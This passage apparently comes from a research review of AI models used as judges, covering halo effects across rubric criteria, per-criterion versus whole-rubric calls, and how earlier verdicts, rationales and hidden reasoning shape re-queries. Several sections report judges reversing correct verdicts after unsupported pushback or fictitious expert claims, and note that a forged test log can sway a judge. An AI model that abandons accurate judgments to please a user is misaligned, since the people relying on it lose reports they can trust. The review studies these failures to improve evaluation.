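On the same essays, no AI judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. This reversed the earlier result, mostly because the human figures had risen, although the human ratings had not changed. The likely reason is that the statistical model estimates an essay's quality from the scores the essay receives. With only the human raters in the model, their overall impressions largely determine that estimate, which leaves little of those impressions in the residuals. Once AI judges outnumber the humans, the estimate mostly reflects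 the AI judges' scores, so a person who disagrees with them about an essay as a whole will have residuals in the same direction on every criterion.

Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved for this reason and because the second comparison came only after an independent review had criticized the first. The first comparison's result was already known by then, and a different result might not have prompted a check at all. To settle the question, someone would have to register the comparison on shared essays in advance.

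### One call per criterion

Sunkavalli also had the six judges in the cheapest price tier score 125 of the Brazilian essays again, with a separate call for each criterion. Residual halo fell for five of the six judges, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16. By the same rough formula, five criteria would now be equivalent to 3.0 independent scores instead of 2.2. The remaining 0.16 may come from an overall impression that the judge forms again in every call, or from real links between criteria that the model leaves out. Sunkavalli added this exploratory test after the planned study, and it did not measure whether the scores became more accurate.

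*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source grading framework that judges each criterion in a separate call by default. With N judges and M criteria, it makes N × M calls for each item. Each call returns either a verdict with a short explanation or a statement that the judge cannot assess the criterion, and the software then combines the verdicts by weight. Separate calls reduce halo and let a developer see which criteria the judge handles badly.

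Rao and Callison-Burch also built a dataset of 100 synthetic chatbot conversations that could reveal whether a judge relies on its general impression. Its six criteria sometimes conflict, for example when a reply sounds natural but gets the facts wrong. When Gemini 3 Flash judged each criterion in a separate call, it matched the reference label 87% of the time on factual accuracy, but only 38% to 58% of the time on the four criteria with graded levels, where it was usually within one step. Judging all six criteria in one reply would show how much the separate calls contribute to this agreement.

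*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, by the same two researchers, provides the best direct comparison of accuracy. In September 2026, three inexpensive judges gave 5,003 verdicts each on 1,021 texts from nine datasets with human labels, first one criterion at a time and then a whole rubric at a time. The researchers also repeated about a tenth of the whole-rubric requests to see how many verdicts change by chance.

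| Judge | Change in accuracy with whole rubric (points) | Same, without learner essays | Verdicts that differed between modes | Verdicts that differed on a whole-rubric rerun | Cost of separate calls, as a multiple of whole-rubric cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +1.5 | −0.5 | 24.3% | 13.8% | 1.82 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +1.4 | −0.7 | 11.6% | 7.4% | 1.79 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +0.3 | +1.2 | 22.6% | 12.1% | 1.23 |

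Separate calls did not make these judges more accurate overall. Luna's and Gemini's gains from whole-rubric judging depended on a single dataset of essays by English learners, where accuracy rose by 5.9 and 6.1 points. Only these two of the 27 changes (three judges on nine datasets) remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The largest losses from whole-rubric judging were 5.3 points for Luna on answers to readers' questions and 4.5 points for Gemini on chatbot replies.

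A halo effect may have helped Luna score the learner essays. Luna scored them far too low in both modes, but less so when it read the whole rubric. In separate calls, it matched the human label 44.6% of the time on cohesion but only 7.8% on phraseology. In one reply, cohesion fell to 32.6% and phraseology rose to 19.4%. We would see this pattern if a halo effect pulled a very harsh phraseology score up towards the others and the cohesion score down. The study doesn't report correlations between criteria, so this is a guess, but it is a reason not to treat higher accuracy as proof of a weaker halo effect.

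Accuracy again stayed steady while many verdicts changed, as it did when Xie and Alanwar changed the other items in a batch. On the texts that the judges read again, switching modes changed 3.5 to 10.3 percentage points more verdicts than a simple rerun did. Contamination between criteria could explain the difference, but there are other possible causes. The two runs were eight days apart, so the models may have changed, and Luna used about half as many reasoning tokens per criterion when it judged them all together.

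Neither mode consistently made the judges agree more with one another. On the seven datasets with graded scales, average agreement among the three judges and the classifier Jev was higher with whole-rubric judging on three, lower on three and unchanged on one. Their agreement with the human labels barely changed.

Separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only about 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini. DeepSeek's cost rose by less, partly because different providers handled its two runs. At list prices, its separate calls would have cost 1.56 times as much. Costs rose less than the number of requests because most of the money goes on the text the judge writes, and it writes a verdict and an explanation for every criterion in either mode. The cost difference grows with the length of the rubric. For Gemini, separate calls cost 1.33 times as much on health conversations with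 about two criteria each and 2.47 times as much on dialogues with ten.

Luna's provider also discounted the repeated instructions, but rarely the text being judged, because each request put the criterion before the text. Putting the text first might extend the discount to it. Separate calls also lose fewer verdicts to failures, because a failed request loses one verdict instead of a whole rubric's. DeepSeek lost 26 verdicts to failures when it judged whole rubrics and nine when it judged criteria separately.

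### Criteria that depend on one another

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric's criteria as mutually independent units. If the criteria are independent, judging each one in a separate call costs more money but loses nothing else. In real rubrics, the criteria often aren't independent. For example, in one of the datasets that Rao and Callison-Burch used, human ratings of correctness correlated at 0.94 with ratings of overall helpfulness.

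When criteria overlap, judging them in separate calls can unfairly penalize a student twice for one mistake. Suppose a history answer gets a date wrong, and the rubric has one criterion for accuracy and another for completeness. The judge marks the date as inaccurate in one call. In another, where it sees only the completeness criterion, it may also decide that the right date is missing. The developer can reduce this risk by showing the whole rubric in every call but asking for a verdict on only one criterion.

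Separate calls don't help when two criteria depend on the same reading of the text. A chemistry student might write that "it loses an electron" without saying which atom "it" is. One criterion asks whether the student identified the right atom, and another asks whether the explanation fits the atom the student chose. In separate calls, the judge could read "it" as sodium for one criterion and chlorine for the other, and award two points that no single reading would earn. When the judge scores both criteria in one reply, it can refer back to the reading it used for the first.

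Some rubrics also make one verdict depend on another, for example by giving a point for the calculation only if the formula is right. The judge then has to use its verdict on the formula to score the calculation, so that influence isn't contamination.

Separate calls are most useful when people will use the individual scores, as when a student wants to know whether to work on grammar or argument, because a halo effect makes those two scores more alike. If only the total matters, a single reply may be good enough, provided it agrees with human labels as well as separate calls do. A developer can also group the criteria that need a common reading of the text in one call and give each of the others its own. To test a group, the developer can run its criteria in both forward and reverse order. If the scores change, at least one of them depends on more than the text and the rubric.

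## Asking the judge again about the same item

When a judge rejects a code change and the developer isn't convinced, the easiest thing to do is ask again in the same chat. The developer could paste in the original request again, write "please reconsider your verdict", or write "I think this change is fine" and give a reason. All of these ask the judge about the same item again, but they test different things.

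Repeating the same question tests whether the judge gives the same verdict again, though in the same chat a matching verdict may be little more than a copy of the first. A neutral request to reconsider gives the judge a chance to find a mistake without suggesting which verdict is better. A challenge favours the other verdict and tests how firmly the judge holds to its first. If the judge reverses, a good argument may have persuaded it, or it may have deferred to the user.

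### Stable verdicts that people disagree with

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, compared all three kinds of request. They had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, at temperature 0, choose the better answer in each of 100 pairs of chatbot answers from two public benchmarks. Two of the 200 verdicts changed when they sent the identical prompt again, and none changed after a neutral request to reconsider.

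Human preferences were available for 86 of the pairs, and the judges agreed with them 67% of the time. They disagreed in more than 50 verdicts, and asking the judges to reconsider corrected none of these. Some of the disagreements may be reasonable, since preferences between chatbot answers are partly a matter of taste. But a team that took an unchanged verdict as a sign of correctness would have thought these judges were almost always right.

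The temperature explains much of this stability, because at temperature 0 even an almost undecided judge gives the same verdict practically every time.

Seeing the first verdict may also discourage the judge from changing it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested this with quiz questions. Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model, chose between two possible latitudes for a city and then gave a final answer. The researchers either left its first answer in the conversation or replaced it with "xx". Some prompts also contained advice from a second, fictitious model with a stated accuracy.

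Across all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its earlier answer 13.1% of the time when that answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. Without advice, it never changed a visible answer, but it changed a hidden one about one time in eight, judging by the averages. Seeing the answer therefore suppressed even the ordinary variation between runs. The effect disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model.

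If judges behave the same way, an unchanged verdict after "please reconsider" is weaker evidence that the verdict is correct than an unchanged verdict in a fresh context. Even in a fresh context, the judge can repeat the same mistake.

### Challenges to the first verdict

Dutta and Moharir also replied to each verdict with messages that favoured the answer the judge had rejected. The messages expressed doubt, claimed that outside experts disagreed, or gave reasons. The judges reversed 49% of their verdicts overall, and 74% after the claim about experts. That claim also lowered their agreement with human preferences from 67% to 48%. Of the reversals that could be compared with a human label, 64% moved away from it.

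The judges were more likely to reverse a verdict that differed from the human preference (54%) than one that matched it (45%). Even so, 64% of the reversals were harmful, because 68% of the first verdicts had matched. If the judges had picked verdicts to reverse at random, 68% of the reversals would have been harmful.

These rates also tell us how much a challenge reveals about the first verdict. Let p be the probability that the first verdict is right, r the share of right verdicts that the judge reverses, and w the share of wrong ones. Then

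P(first verdict right | judge keeps it) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − w)]

P(first verdict right | judge reverses it) = pr / [pr + (1 − p)w]

With p = 0.68, r = 0.45 and w = 0.54, the first verdict is 72% likely to be correct if the judge keeps it and 64% likely if the judge reverses it. The developer started at 68%, so they have learned very little from the challenge. Even after a reversal, the first verdict is more likely to be correct than the second.

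Accepting the revised verdicts improves accuracy only if the judge corrects more mistakes than it introduces:

(1 − p)w > pr, or equivalently p < w/(r + w)

For these judges, the threshold is about 55%. They agreed with people more often than that, so a developer who wanted to match human preferences should have used the judges' first answers rather than their revised ones.

### When the challenge names either answer

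Dutta and Moharir ran a counterbalanced test in which the answer each message favoured did not depend on the judge's verdict. In this test, the judges reversed only 19.4% of their verdicts, and 31.7% after the claim about experts.

The observed reversal rate was only 19.4% partly because about half of these messages supported the answer the judge had already chosen, which gave it no reason to switch. If opposing messages still caused a reversal 49% of the time and supportive ones never did, the overall rate would be about 24%, not far from the observed figure.

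But in that case the verdicts should also have moved 24 points towards the named answers, and instead they moved a net 2 points or so away. The judges chose the named answer 51.3% of the time after a neutral request and 49.4% after a challenge. Since 19.4% of verdicts moved in total, this implies that about 9% of all verdicts moved towards the named answer and about 11% moved away.

Of the verdicts that could have moved in each direction, opposing messages reversed about 18% and supportive messages about 21%, which is strange. Having half the messages agree with the judge can't explain this, because the opposing half should still have worked as well as before.

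Perhaps the judges took any comment on their verdict as a sign that it was wrong, even when the comment supported it. That would explain the reversals after supportive messages, but not why opposing messages became much less effective. Different wording in the two tests might explain the drop. Until someone runs both tests with identical messages, we shouldn't treat either 49% or 19.4% as a general reversal rate, even for these two models.

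The result also depends on when the conversation stops. In one counterbalanced run, judges received three messages in a row after each of 59 verdicts. After the first message, which expressed doubt, 10.2% of the verdicts differed from the original. This rose to 39.0% after the claim about experts, then fell to 18.6% after a message with reasons. Some judges had therefore switched and then switched back. A developer who stopped after the second message would have recorded about twice as many reversals as one who sent all three.

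### Judges from 2025 and 2026

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini date from 2024, but *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tests nine newer judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judges assessed whether texts were safe, toxic or AI-written, and whether answers to political questions hedged or refused. Each judge gave either a two-way verdict, such as "safe" or "unsafe", or a score from 1 to 5. The table shows how many verdicts changed after a single reply.

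| Reply to the first verdict | Two-way verdicts reversed | Scores changed by two or more points |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure about that assessment? Please reconsider carefully." | 14.0% | 0.5% |
| The user disagrees and gives an argument | 19.4% | 5.8% |
| An expert disagrees, with an argument | 21.5% | 6.2% |
| Three independent reviewers disagree, with arguments | 32.3% | 22.0% |

The scores look steadier partly because a change from 4 to 3 doesn't count. Ten identical repeats in fresh contexts changed about 5.5% of two-way verdicts on average, so random variation alone doesn't explain the changes after "Are you sure?"

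The newer judges differed greatly. Averaged over the four replies, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 7% of its verdicts and GPT-5 changed 32%. OpenAI's models did not improve steadily from one version to the next. Across six kinds of pressure, most lasting up to ten turns, GPT-5 kept 42% of its verdicts, GPT-5.2 kept 70% and GPT-5.4 kept 59%.

Stability under repetition was again a poor predictor of stability under challenge. Of the nine judges, Claude Opus 4.6 changed the fewest verdicts, only 2%, when the researchers repeated the prompt, added irrelevant characters or swapped the order of two arguments. Under sustained pressure it changed 44%, the fourth-highest rate.

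Where the data had correct labels, 56% to 63% of the changes under scripted pressure moved away from them. For two-way verdicts, any figure above 50% means that the reversals lowered accuracy. If a judge reverses 20% of its verdicts and 60% of the reversals are harmful, its accuracy falls by 4 percentage points. As with the older judges, these figures don't show that right verdicts were easier to overturn, since a judge that was right 75% of the time and reversed at random would move away from the label in 75% of its reversals.

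The researchers deliberately chose borderline items, which inflated these rates. On an ordinary sample from one safety dataset, scripted pressure over ten turns changed 12% to 20% of verdicts, compared with 18% to 29% on the borderline sample. But when other language models adapted their arguments to the judge's replies, at least one of the three models tested overturned about 70% of the verdicts in both samples.

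The best predictor of which verdicts would change was how many of the nine judges had initially agreed. This correlated with the reversal rate at an average strength of 0.59, compared with 0.42 for one judge's consistency over repeats. Dutta and Moharir found a similar pattern with their two judges, which reversed 43% of verdicts on pairs where they had initially agreed and 75% where they had not. A developer who wants to know whether a verdict is likely to change would learn more by asking other judges than by asking the same one again.

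### The same argument, presented side by side

A judge may give an argument more weight because a user raises it as an objection. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested this on multiple-choice questions, using a model's answer and a conflicting answer from another model, both with reasoning. In one version, the model received the conflicting answer as the user's next message. In the other, it saw both answers in a single new prompt and was asked to pick the more accurate one.

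Seven of the eight models switched more often when the conflicting answer came as a reply than when the two answers were shown side by side. GPT-4.1 gave up 23.5% of its right answers after a reply, compared with 13.4% side by side, and 49.0% of its wrong answers, compared with 39.7%. By the rule above, a reply improves GPT-4.1's accuracy only if its first answer has less than a 68% chance of being right. For a side-by-side comparison, the threshold is 75%.

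Suppose GPT-4.1 marks an exam and gets 90% of its verdicts right, and every student appeals with an argument for the opposite verdict. If the same rates applied, appeals by reply would lower its accuracy to about 74%, and side-by-side appeals to about 82%. Appeals would work better if students mostly challenged verdicts that were wrong.

A confident tone can sway a model more than reasons can. On average, the models switched answers 56.1% of the time after a full line of reasoning in formal language, but 84.5% of the time after only "The answer should be" followed by the other option. This bare assertion was also less useful, because it overturned right answers (75.7%) almost as often as wrong ones (92.9%).

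### Can a model correct itself by seeing its earlier answers?

There is also evidence that seeing earlier answers can help. Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025), in *B-score*, asked eight models the same question 30 times in fresh contexts and 30 times in one conversation, without any challenge or request to reconsider. For each possible answer a, they calculated

B-score(a) = share of a in fresh contexts − share of a in the conversation

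When asked for a random digit in fresh contexts, GPT-4o chose 7 about 70% of the time. When asked repeatedly in one conversation, where it could see its earlier answers, it chose 7 only about 10% of the time. The B-score for 7 is the difference, about 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60, which correctly indicates that GPT-4o favours 7 when it has no history.

A developer could calculate the same score for a judge. If the judge rejects a code change in 24 of 30 fresh contexts but in only 12 of 30 turns of one conversation, its B-score for rejection is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. If it rejects the change 24 times in both, the score is zero. In the first case, the verdicts in the conversation count as contaminated because the earlier ones influenced the later ones without adding evidence about the code. Vo and colleagues treat such contamination as a warning that the fresh verdict may be unreliable.

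When GPT-4o had to choose at random among four options, the answer it gave most often in separate conversations fell from 77% of its responses to 29% when it was asked repeatedly in one conversation, close to the ideal 25%. On hard factual questions, the share fell from 68% to 39%. On easy questions, which GPT-4o nearly always got right, it hardly changed. Across all eight models, the share fell by an average of 41 percentage points on random-choice questions.

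The improvement on random questions doesn't carry over to judging. A model asked for random digits should look at its earlier answers and avoid favouring one digit. But a code change doesn't become more acceptable because the judge has rejected it several times, and a judge that varied its verdicts for balance would be wrong more often on clear cases. On hard questions, the more varied answers do suggest that the model was unsure, but they aren't necessarily more accurate.

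The B-score's value for judging therefore depends on how well it detects errors. Vo and colleagues tested it as a second filter that rejected answers whose B-score was too high. This improved decisions about which answers to accept by 9.3 percentage points on their own questions. For standard benchmarks, they report the gain as 2.9 points in one place and 4.8 in another.

However, most of the benchmark gain came from adding the B-score to a filter based on the model's stated confidence, which worked badly by itself. When the first filter already used the 30 fresh answers, the B-score added only 0.2 to 0.8 points for the four models tested. The thresholds were also chosen to give the highest accuracy, which makes any filter look better unless it is then tested on new questions. So a developer who has already collected 30 fresh verdicts may gain little from 30 more in one chat.

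A single re-query is even less informative. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly and found that the answer probabilities drifted at first and settled only after enough repetitions. A developer who stops after asking twice would get the second answer while the probabilities are still drifting.

### When a revision is warranted

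The judge should change its verdict only if the new turn contains evidence about the item, such as a log from the developer showing that the code passes a test the judge expected it to fail. Being asked "Are you sure?" is not a reason to change the verdict, because the question contains no evidence about the item.

Arguments are harder to classify. "Line 40 writes to the file after line 38 has closed it" adds no new fact, because the judge already has the code, but it may point out something the judge overlooked. The judge can check the claim by reading the two lines. It should treat an argument as evidence to the extent that it can verify the argument against the item.

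The judge can't verify the claim "an expert disagrees with you" in this way. A real expert's opinion is evidence, and Bayes' rule determines how much weight it deserves. *BASIL* (2025) uses that rule as its standard for distinguishing rational updates from sycophantic ones. But anyone can type that an expert disagrees, and the experts in the challenges described above were fictitious. The developer is often better placed than the judge to know whether the expert exists.

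Even genuine evidence can move a model too far. When Kumaran and colleagues hid Gemma's first answer from the model, opposing advice changed its confidence on average 2.6 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule, while supporting advice changed it by about the right amount.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that a revision should be assessed by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer is right. If a developer forges a convincing test log and the judge approves bad code because of it, the revision is warranted despite the wrong verdict. It is unwarranted for the judge to change its verdict only because someone asked "Are you sure?", even if doing so corrects a mistake. This distinction is lost in counts of harmful and helpful reversals, which record only the outcome.

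Making a judge less likely to change its answer doesn't solve the problem. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a more credible source, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Half of the suggestions were correct, so Opus 5 also rejected many useful corrections.

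Training can create the same problem. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained small open-weight models to keep correct answers when a user pushed back without evidence. On a fact-checking task, this reduced Llama 3.1 8B's unsupported reversals by 32.9 percentage points, but it also reduced the model's corrections after seeing real evidence by 53.7 points. Training models both to resist unsupported pushback and to update on evidence lessened the conflict between these goals but did not eliminate it.

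A developer can check whether evidence caused a particular revision by replaying the conversation with the evidence removed and the rest of the message unchanged. For example, "I think this change is fine, because the attached log shows the test passing" becomes "I think this change is fine". If the judge reverses its verdict just as often without the log, the log wasn't the reason. The developer needs to replay each version a few times, since a single reversal could be chance.

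## Earlier reasoning and stated confidence left in view

A first judgment can leave up to four things in the conversation: the verdict (a word or a number), a written rationale, a stated confidence such as "90% sure", and, if the judge is a reasoning model, the hidden reasoning it produced before replying. That reasoning can stay in the context even though the developer never sees it.

If the judge explained an earlier "no", its next judgment can draw on the explanation's claims about the code as well as the verdict. The judge can either check those claims or rely on them without checking.

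### What the next turn contains

The visible reply goes into the next request in full, including any rationale and stated confidence. What happens to the hidden reasoning depends on the model. The table combines the rules in Anthropic's *Thinking*, OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* and Moonshot AI's *Thinking Models*, which covers the Kimi models.

| Models | Hidden reasoning from earlier turns, by default | Can the developer change this? |
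|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5 and later models in each line | Kept | Yes |
| Earlier Claude models | Dropped | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 | Kept | Yes |
| OpenAI models before GPT-5.6 | Dropped | No |
| DeepSeek V4 | Dropped, unless the model used a tool in that turn | No |
| Kimi K3 and K2.7-code | Kept | No |
| Kimi K2.6 | Dropped | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | Dropped | No |

Even where the default is to keep earlier reasoning, the model won't see it if the developer's code saves and resends only the visible text.

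The transcript is a poor guide to what the judge sees. On the Claude models, any thinking text that a developer can read is a summary by a different model, and the newest models return none unless the developer asks for it. The full reasoning is sent in encrypted form. Even if the transcript shows only "no", the judge may therefore see pages of its earlier argument against the code on the next turn. Upgrading a judge from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 also changes what it sees at a re-query, even if the prompts stay the same. OpenAI's responses report which setting applied, so the team can check.

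Asking a second model in the same chat often removes the first model's hidden reasoning but leaves its visible rationale. OpenAI drops earlier reasoning when the developer switches to another model family. Claude Opus 5.5 can't read Claude Fable 5.1's reasoning, but Fable 5.1 can read Opus 5.5's on Anthropic's own platform.

Keeping the reasoning makes sense for agents, because a model that has just found a bug shouldn't have to find it again before fixing it. Anthropic writes that keeping it has no negative effect on performance. That may well be true when the model is continuing a task, but a second judgment is meant to check the first.

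### How a false claim survives

Suppose a student proves that n² + n is even for every whole number n. The first paragraph of the proof covers even n, and the second covers odd n. The rubric allows at most 2 points out of 5 if a case is missing. The judge overlooks the second paragraph, gives a 2 and writes, "The proof omits the case where n is odd."

The developer replies, "Grade this answer again." The context now holds a proof that covers the odd case and a sentence that denies it. The second judgment could then go like this:

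1. The judge has to establish whether the proof covers every case.
2. Its earlier reply answers that question directly, in words close to the rubric's. To get the answer from the proof, it would have to work through the second paragraph.
3. It writes that the proof omits the odd case, and this sentence joins the context for everything it writes next.
4. It applies the rubric correctly and gives a 2.

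Step 4 is valid, so a reader who checks only whether the score follows from the reasons will find nothing wrong. The claim can also spread further than a copied score. If the developer asks for feedback for the student, the judge may well repeat the claim about the missing case, whereas it could not tell from a score of 2 alone what was supposed to be wrong.

The judge might also reread the proof. Suppose it misreads such proofs 10% of the time in a fresh context, and when asked again, it accepts its earlier reading half the time and otherwise rereads the proof with the same 10% error rate. After a misreading, the second judgment is wrong with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55%, so asking again corrects only 45% of the mistakes, compared with 90% in a fresh context. As with copied votes, measuring overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

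A rationale can also help. If the first judgment found a real gap that the judge usually misses, the rationale keeps that finding in view, while a fresh context would probably lose it. So it matters a lot whether the judge checks the rationale's claims. Claims about what a text contains are easier to check than claims that something is missing, because the rationale can quote the relevant passage.

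### Separating the verdict from its reasons

A researcher could measure these influences by collecting a set of first judgments and repeating each query, word for word, under four conditions. The figures in the last column are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Arm | Verdict visible | Rationale visible | Second verdict matches the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | No | 60% |
| Verdict only | Yes | No | 70% |
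| Rationale only | No | Yes | 80% |
| Both | Yes | Yes | 85% |

Here the verdict alone adds 10 points and the rationale alone adds 20. Together they add 25 rather than 30, so their influences partly overlap:

interaction = both − verdict only − rationale only + neither = 85 − 70 − 80 + 60 = −5 points

The "neither" group should keep the earlier turn but fill it with a placeholder, so that all four conversations have the same structure. A fifth group with a fresh context would show whether having an earlier turn matters regardless of what it contains.

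The main difficulty is that a rationale usually reveals the verdict, even if the researcher deletes the score. Anyone who reads "omits the case where n is odd" can guess that the score was low. To get around this, the researcher can replace one true claim in the rationale with a false one in half of the trials and check whether the second rationale repeats it. A follow-up question such as "Which cases does the proof cover?" would help to show whether the judge had reread the proof.

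All four arms have to exclude hidden reasoning from earlier turns, because it would reintroduce both the verdict and the reasons. OpenAI has a setting for this on the models that keep reasoning, and Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a setting that clears thinking from earlier turns.

Hidden reasoning is harder to study separately because Anthropic encrypts it, so a researcher can keep it or drop it but can't plant a false claim in it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, changing an earlier message on the company's newest models also invalidates all later thinking. The request then fails, or the model answers without that thinking. Anthropic introduced this restriction to stop rivals from extracting Claude's reasoning to train their own models. For several of the models, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026. Researchers who run an open-weight model on their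 own machines can edit both the messages and the reasoning.

The experiment would also need about 350 items per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70%. Fewer are usually enough if every item goes through all the arms.

### Errors left in the history

Each of the closest published studies covers part of this design. Kumaran and colleagues hid or showed Gemma's first answer to a quiz question, which is close to the "neither" and "verdict only" arms. They ran a further experiment to test whether the model was just copying its visible answer without reading the second prompt. Gemma still changed its answer less often when the first answer was visible (17.2% of the time) than when it was hidden (33.2%). A visible answer also raised the model's confidence, which simple copying wouldn't explain.

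*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) keeps the texts fixed and varies a cue that carries no evidence about them. The judge sees no cue, a true one, a reversed one or a placebo, or sees the cue only after judging. The study measures the cue's effects on the verdict and on the explanation separately, which the four arms would need. But it doesn't test the effect of a judge's own earlier rationale.

One remedy in that study is to have the judge write notes on each criterion, with cited passages, and then score strictly from those notes. This should stop a verdict from shaping the reasons for it. It would help less with the false claim in the proof example, where a mistaken note would determine the score and no cited passage would expose the mistake.

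Judges are also swayed by other writers' reasoning. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that weak judges often overrated wrong answers that came with fluent reasoning. Strong judges were more selective, but high-quality misleading reasoning still fooled them. The paper also notes that checking a chain of reasoning usually takes more ability than checking an answer, because a chain has more steps to verify. A judge that misread a proof may therefore struggle to catch the mistake in its own rationale.

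The clearest causal evidence that a model's earlier errors lead to later ones comes from long, simple tasks. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), researchers controlled the share of wrong answers in a model's conversation history. The higher the share, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. A history with no errors showed how much of the decline was due to length alone. Larger models were no more resistant to earlier errors. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes the tasks as looking up words in a dictionary and keeping a running sum, and adds that the effect disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

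That is encouraging for judges that reason, but a false rationale in the history differs from a wrong sum because it gives the model a reason to repeat the mistake. It is also unclear whether reasoning would protect a model whose context still includes the reasoning behind its earlier errors.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews similar evidence from agents. In repeated runs of one benchmark, with the same model and task, the rate of deviation from the usual path was 22.7 points higher when the previous step had also deviated. The review treats this comparison and the injected errors as support for a causal effect. It is more cautious about studies that only observe errors clustering together, since a hard task can cause both the early errors and the late ones.

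The review also models an agent's run as clean, contaminated or failed, and finds that long-run survival depends mainly on how often the agent detects an error and recovers. Similarly, if each re-query of a judge exposes a false claim with probability r, the claim goes undetected through k re-queries with probability (1 − r)ᵏ. If r is 20%, the claim has a 51% chance of going undetected through three re-queries.

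### Revised answers with and without their history

Ye and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in 2024. Six models answered 500 open-ended questions and then refined their answers. Each model scored its refined answers twice, once without the conversation that produced them and once with it.

| Judge | Refined answer alone | With its history | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 5.23 | 4.94 | −0.29 |
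| GPT-4o | 7.44 | 7.20 | −0.24 |
| GLM-4 | 7.64 | 7.73 | +0.09 |
| Qwen2 72B | 7.29 | 7.39 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8.31 | 8.45 | +0.14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.51 | 7.68 | +0.17 |

Four scores rose and two fell, and the average change was almost exactly zero. Ye and colleagues report the size of each change without its sign, so their "error rate" doesn't show that the scores moved in different directions. They also give no margins of error, and the smallest changes could be due to chance.

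The history contained the original answer but no earlier score, so one judge may have raised its score because the revision looked good beside the original. Another may have reacted to how little the revision had fixed. The test shows that these older models could react to an item's history, but it didn't measure the effect of an earlier verdict or rationale.

### Confidence over five turns

If a judge reports 90% confidence twice in the same chat, the second figure may just be a copy of the first. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) studied how stated confidence changes over a conversation. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 on answering questions, not on judging other people's work. In the main condition, each model got only 15 questions (five factual, five technical and five open-ended), each with four follow-ups such as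 "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?"

Claude's average confidence fell by 3.2 percentage points between the first turn and the fifth (p = 0.029). GPT-5.2's rose by 0.7 points and Gemini's by 0.1, and either change could be due to chance. Claude's fall came almost entirely from the five open-ended questions, where its confidence fell by an average of 9.4 points. No model's confidence changed on the factual questions.

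Even these figures are uncertain. According to the study, confidence was measured from the follow-up "What are you most and least confident about in your answer?", which appeared once in each conversation, at a random position. One reading per conversation isn't enough to measure a change within it. The question also invites the model to list its doubts, so it is less neutral than intended.

The more striking claim is about calibration error, the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a model is almost certain of 15 answers and 10 are right, the error is about 0.33. As a control, Harshavardhan asked the same questions five times in fresh contexts. The table gives the calibration error at each turn or repeat.

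| Model | Condition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fresh repeats | 0.327 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One conversation | 0.331 | 0.199 | 0.332 | 0.066 | 0.333 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Fresh repeats | 0.292 | 0.055 | 0.059 | 0.095 | 0.112 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One conversation | 0.352 | 0.115 | 0.344 | 0.076 | 0.320 |
| GPT-5.2 | Fresh repeats | 0.354 | 0.123 | 0.077 | 0.084 | 0.144 |
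| GPT-5.2 | One conversation | 0.355 | 0.196 | 0.484 | 0.059 | 0.629 |

Harshavardhan concludes that calibration naturally improves when a model is asked a question again, and that having its earlier answers in context prevents this. But one fresh call can't affect another, so "repeat 2" is only a label, and swapping the labels should make no difference on average. A fall from 0.327 to 0.005 therefore points to a problem with the measurement.

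The difference between the errors of 0.327 and 0.005 may come from how Gemini's five open-ended answers were scored. We would expect an error of 0.327 if Gemini was nearly certain of every answer and only its ten factual and technical answers were marked right. An error of 0.005 would fit if all 15 were marked right. The study defines its open-ended questions as having no single correct answer, yet scores them as right or wrong, and acknowledges that this scoring may be noisy.

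Random noise is not enough to explain the pattern, though. If each open-ended answer has a fixed chance of being marked "right", the chance of one wrong mark followed by four right ones is at most 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or 8%. The chance of this happening on all five questions is at most about 4 in a million. More likely, the first call was scored differently from the others, which would also explain why all three models improved so sharply at the second repeat.

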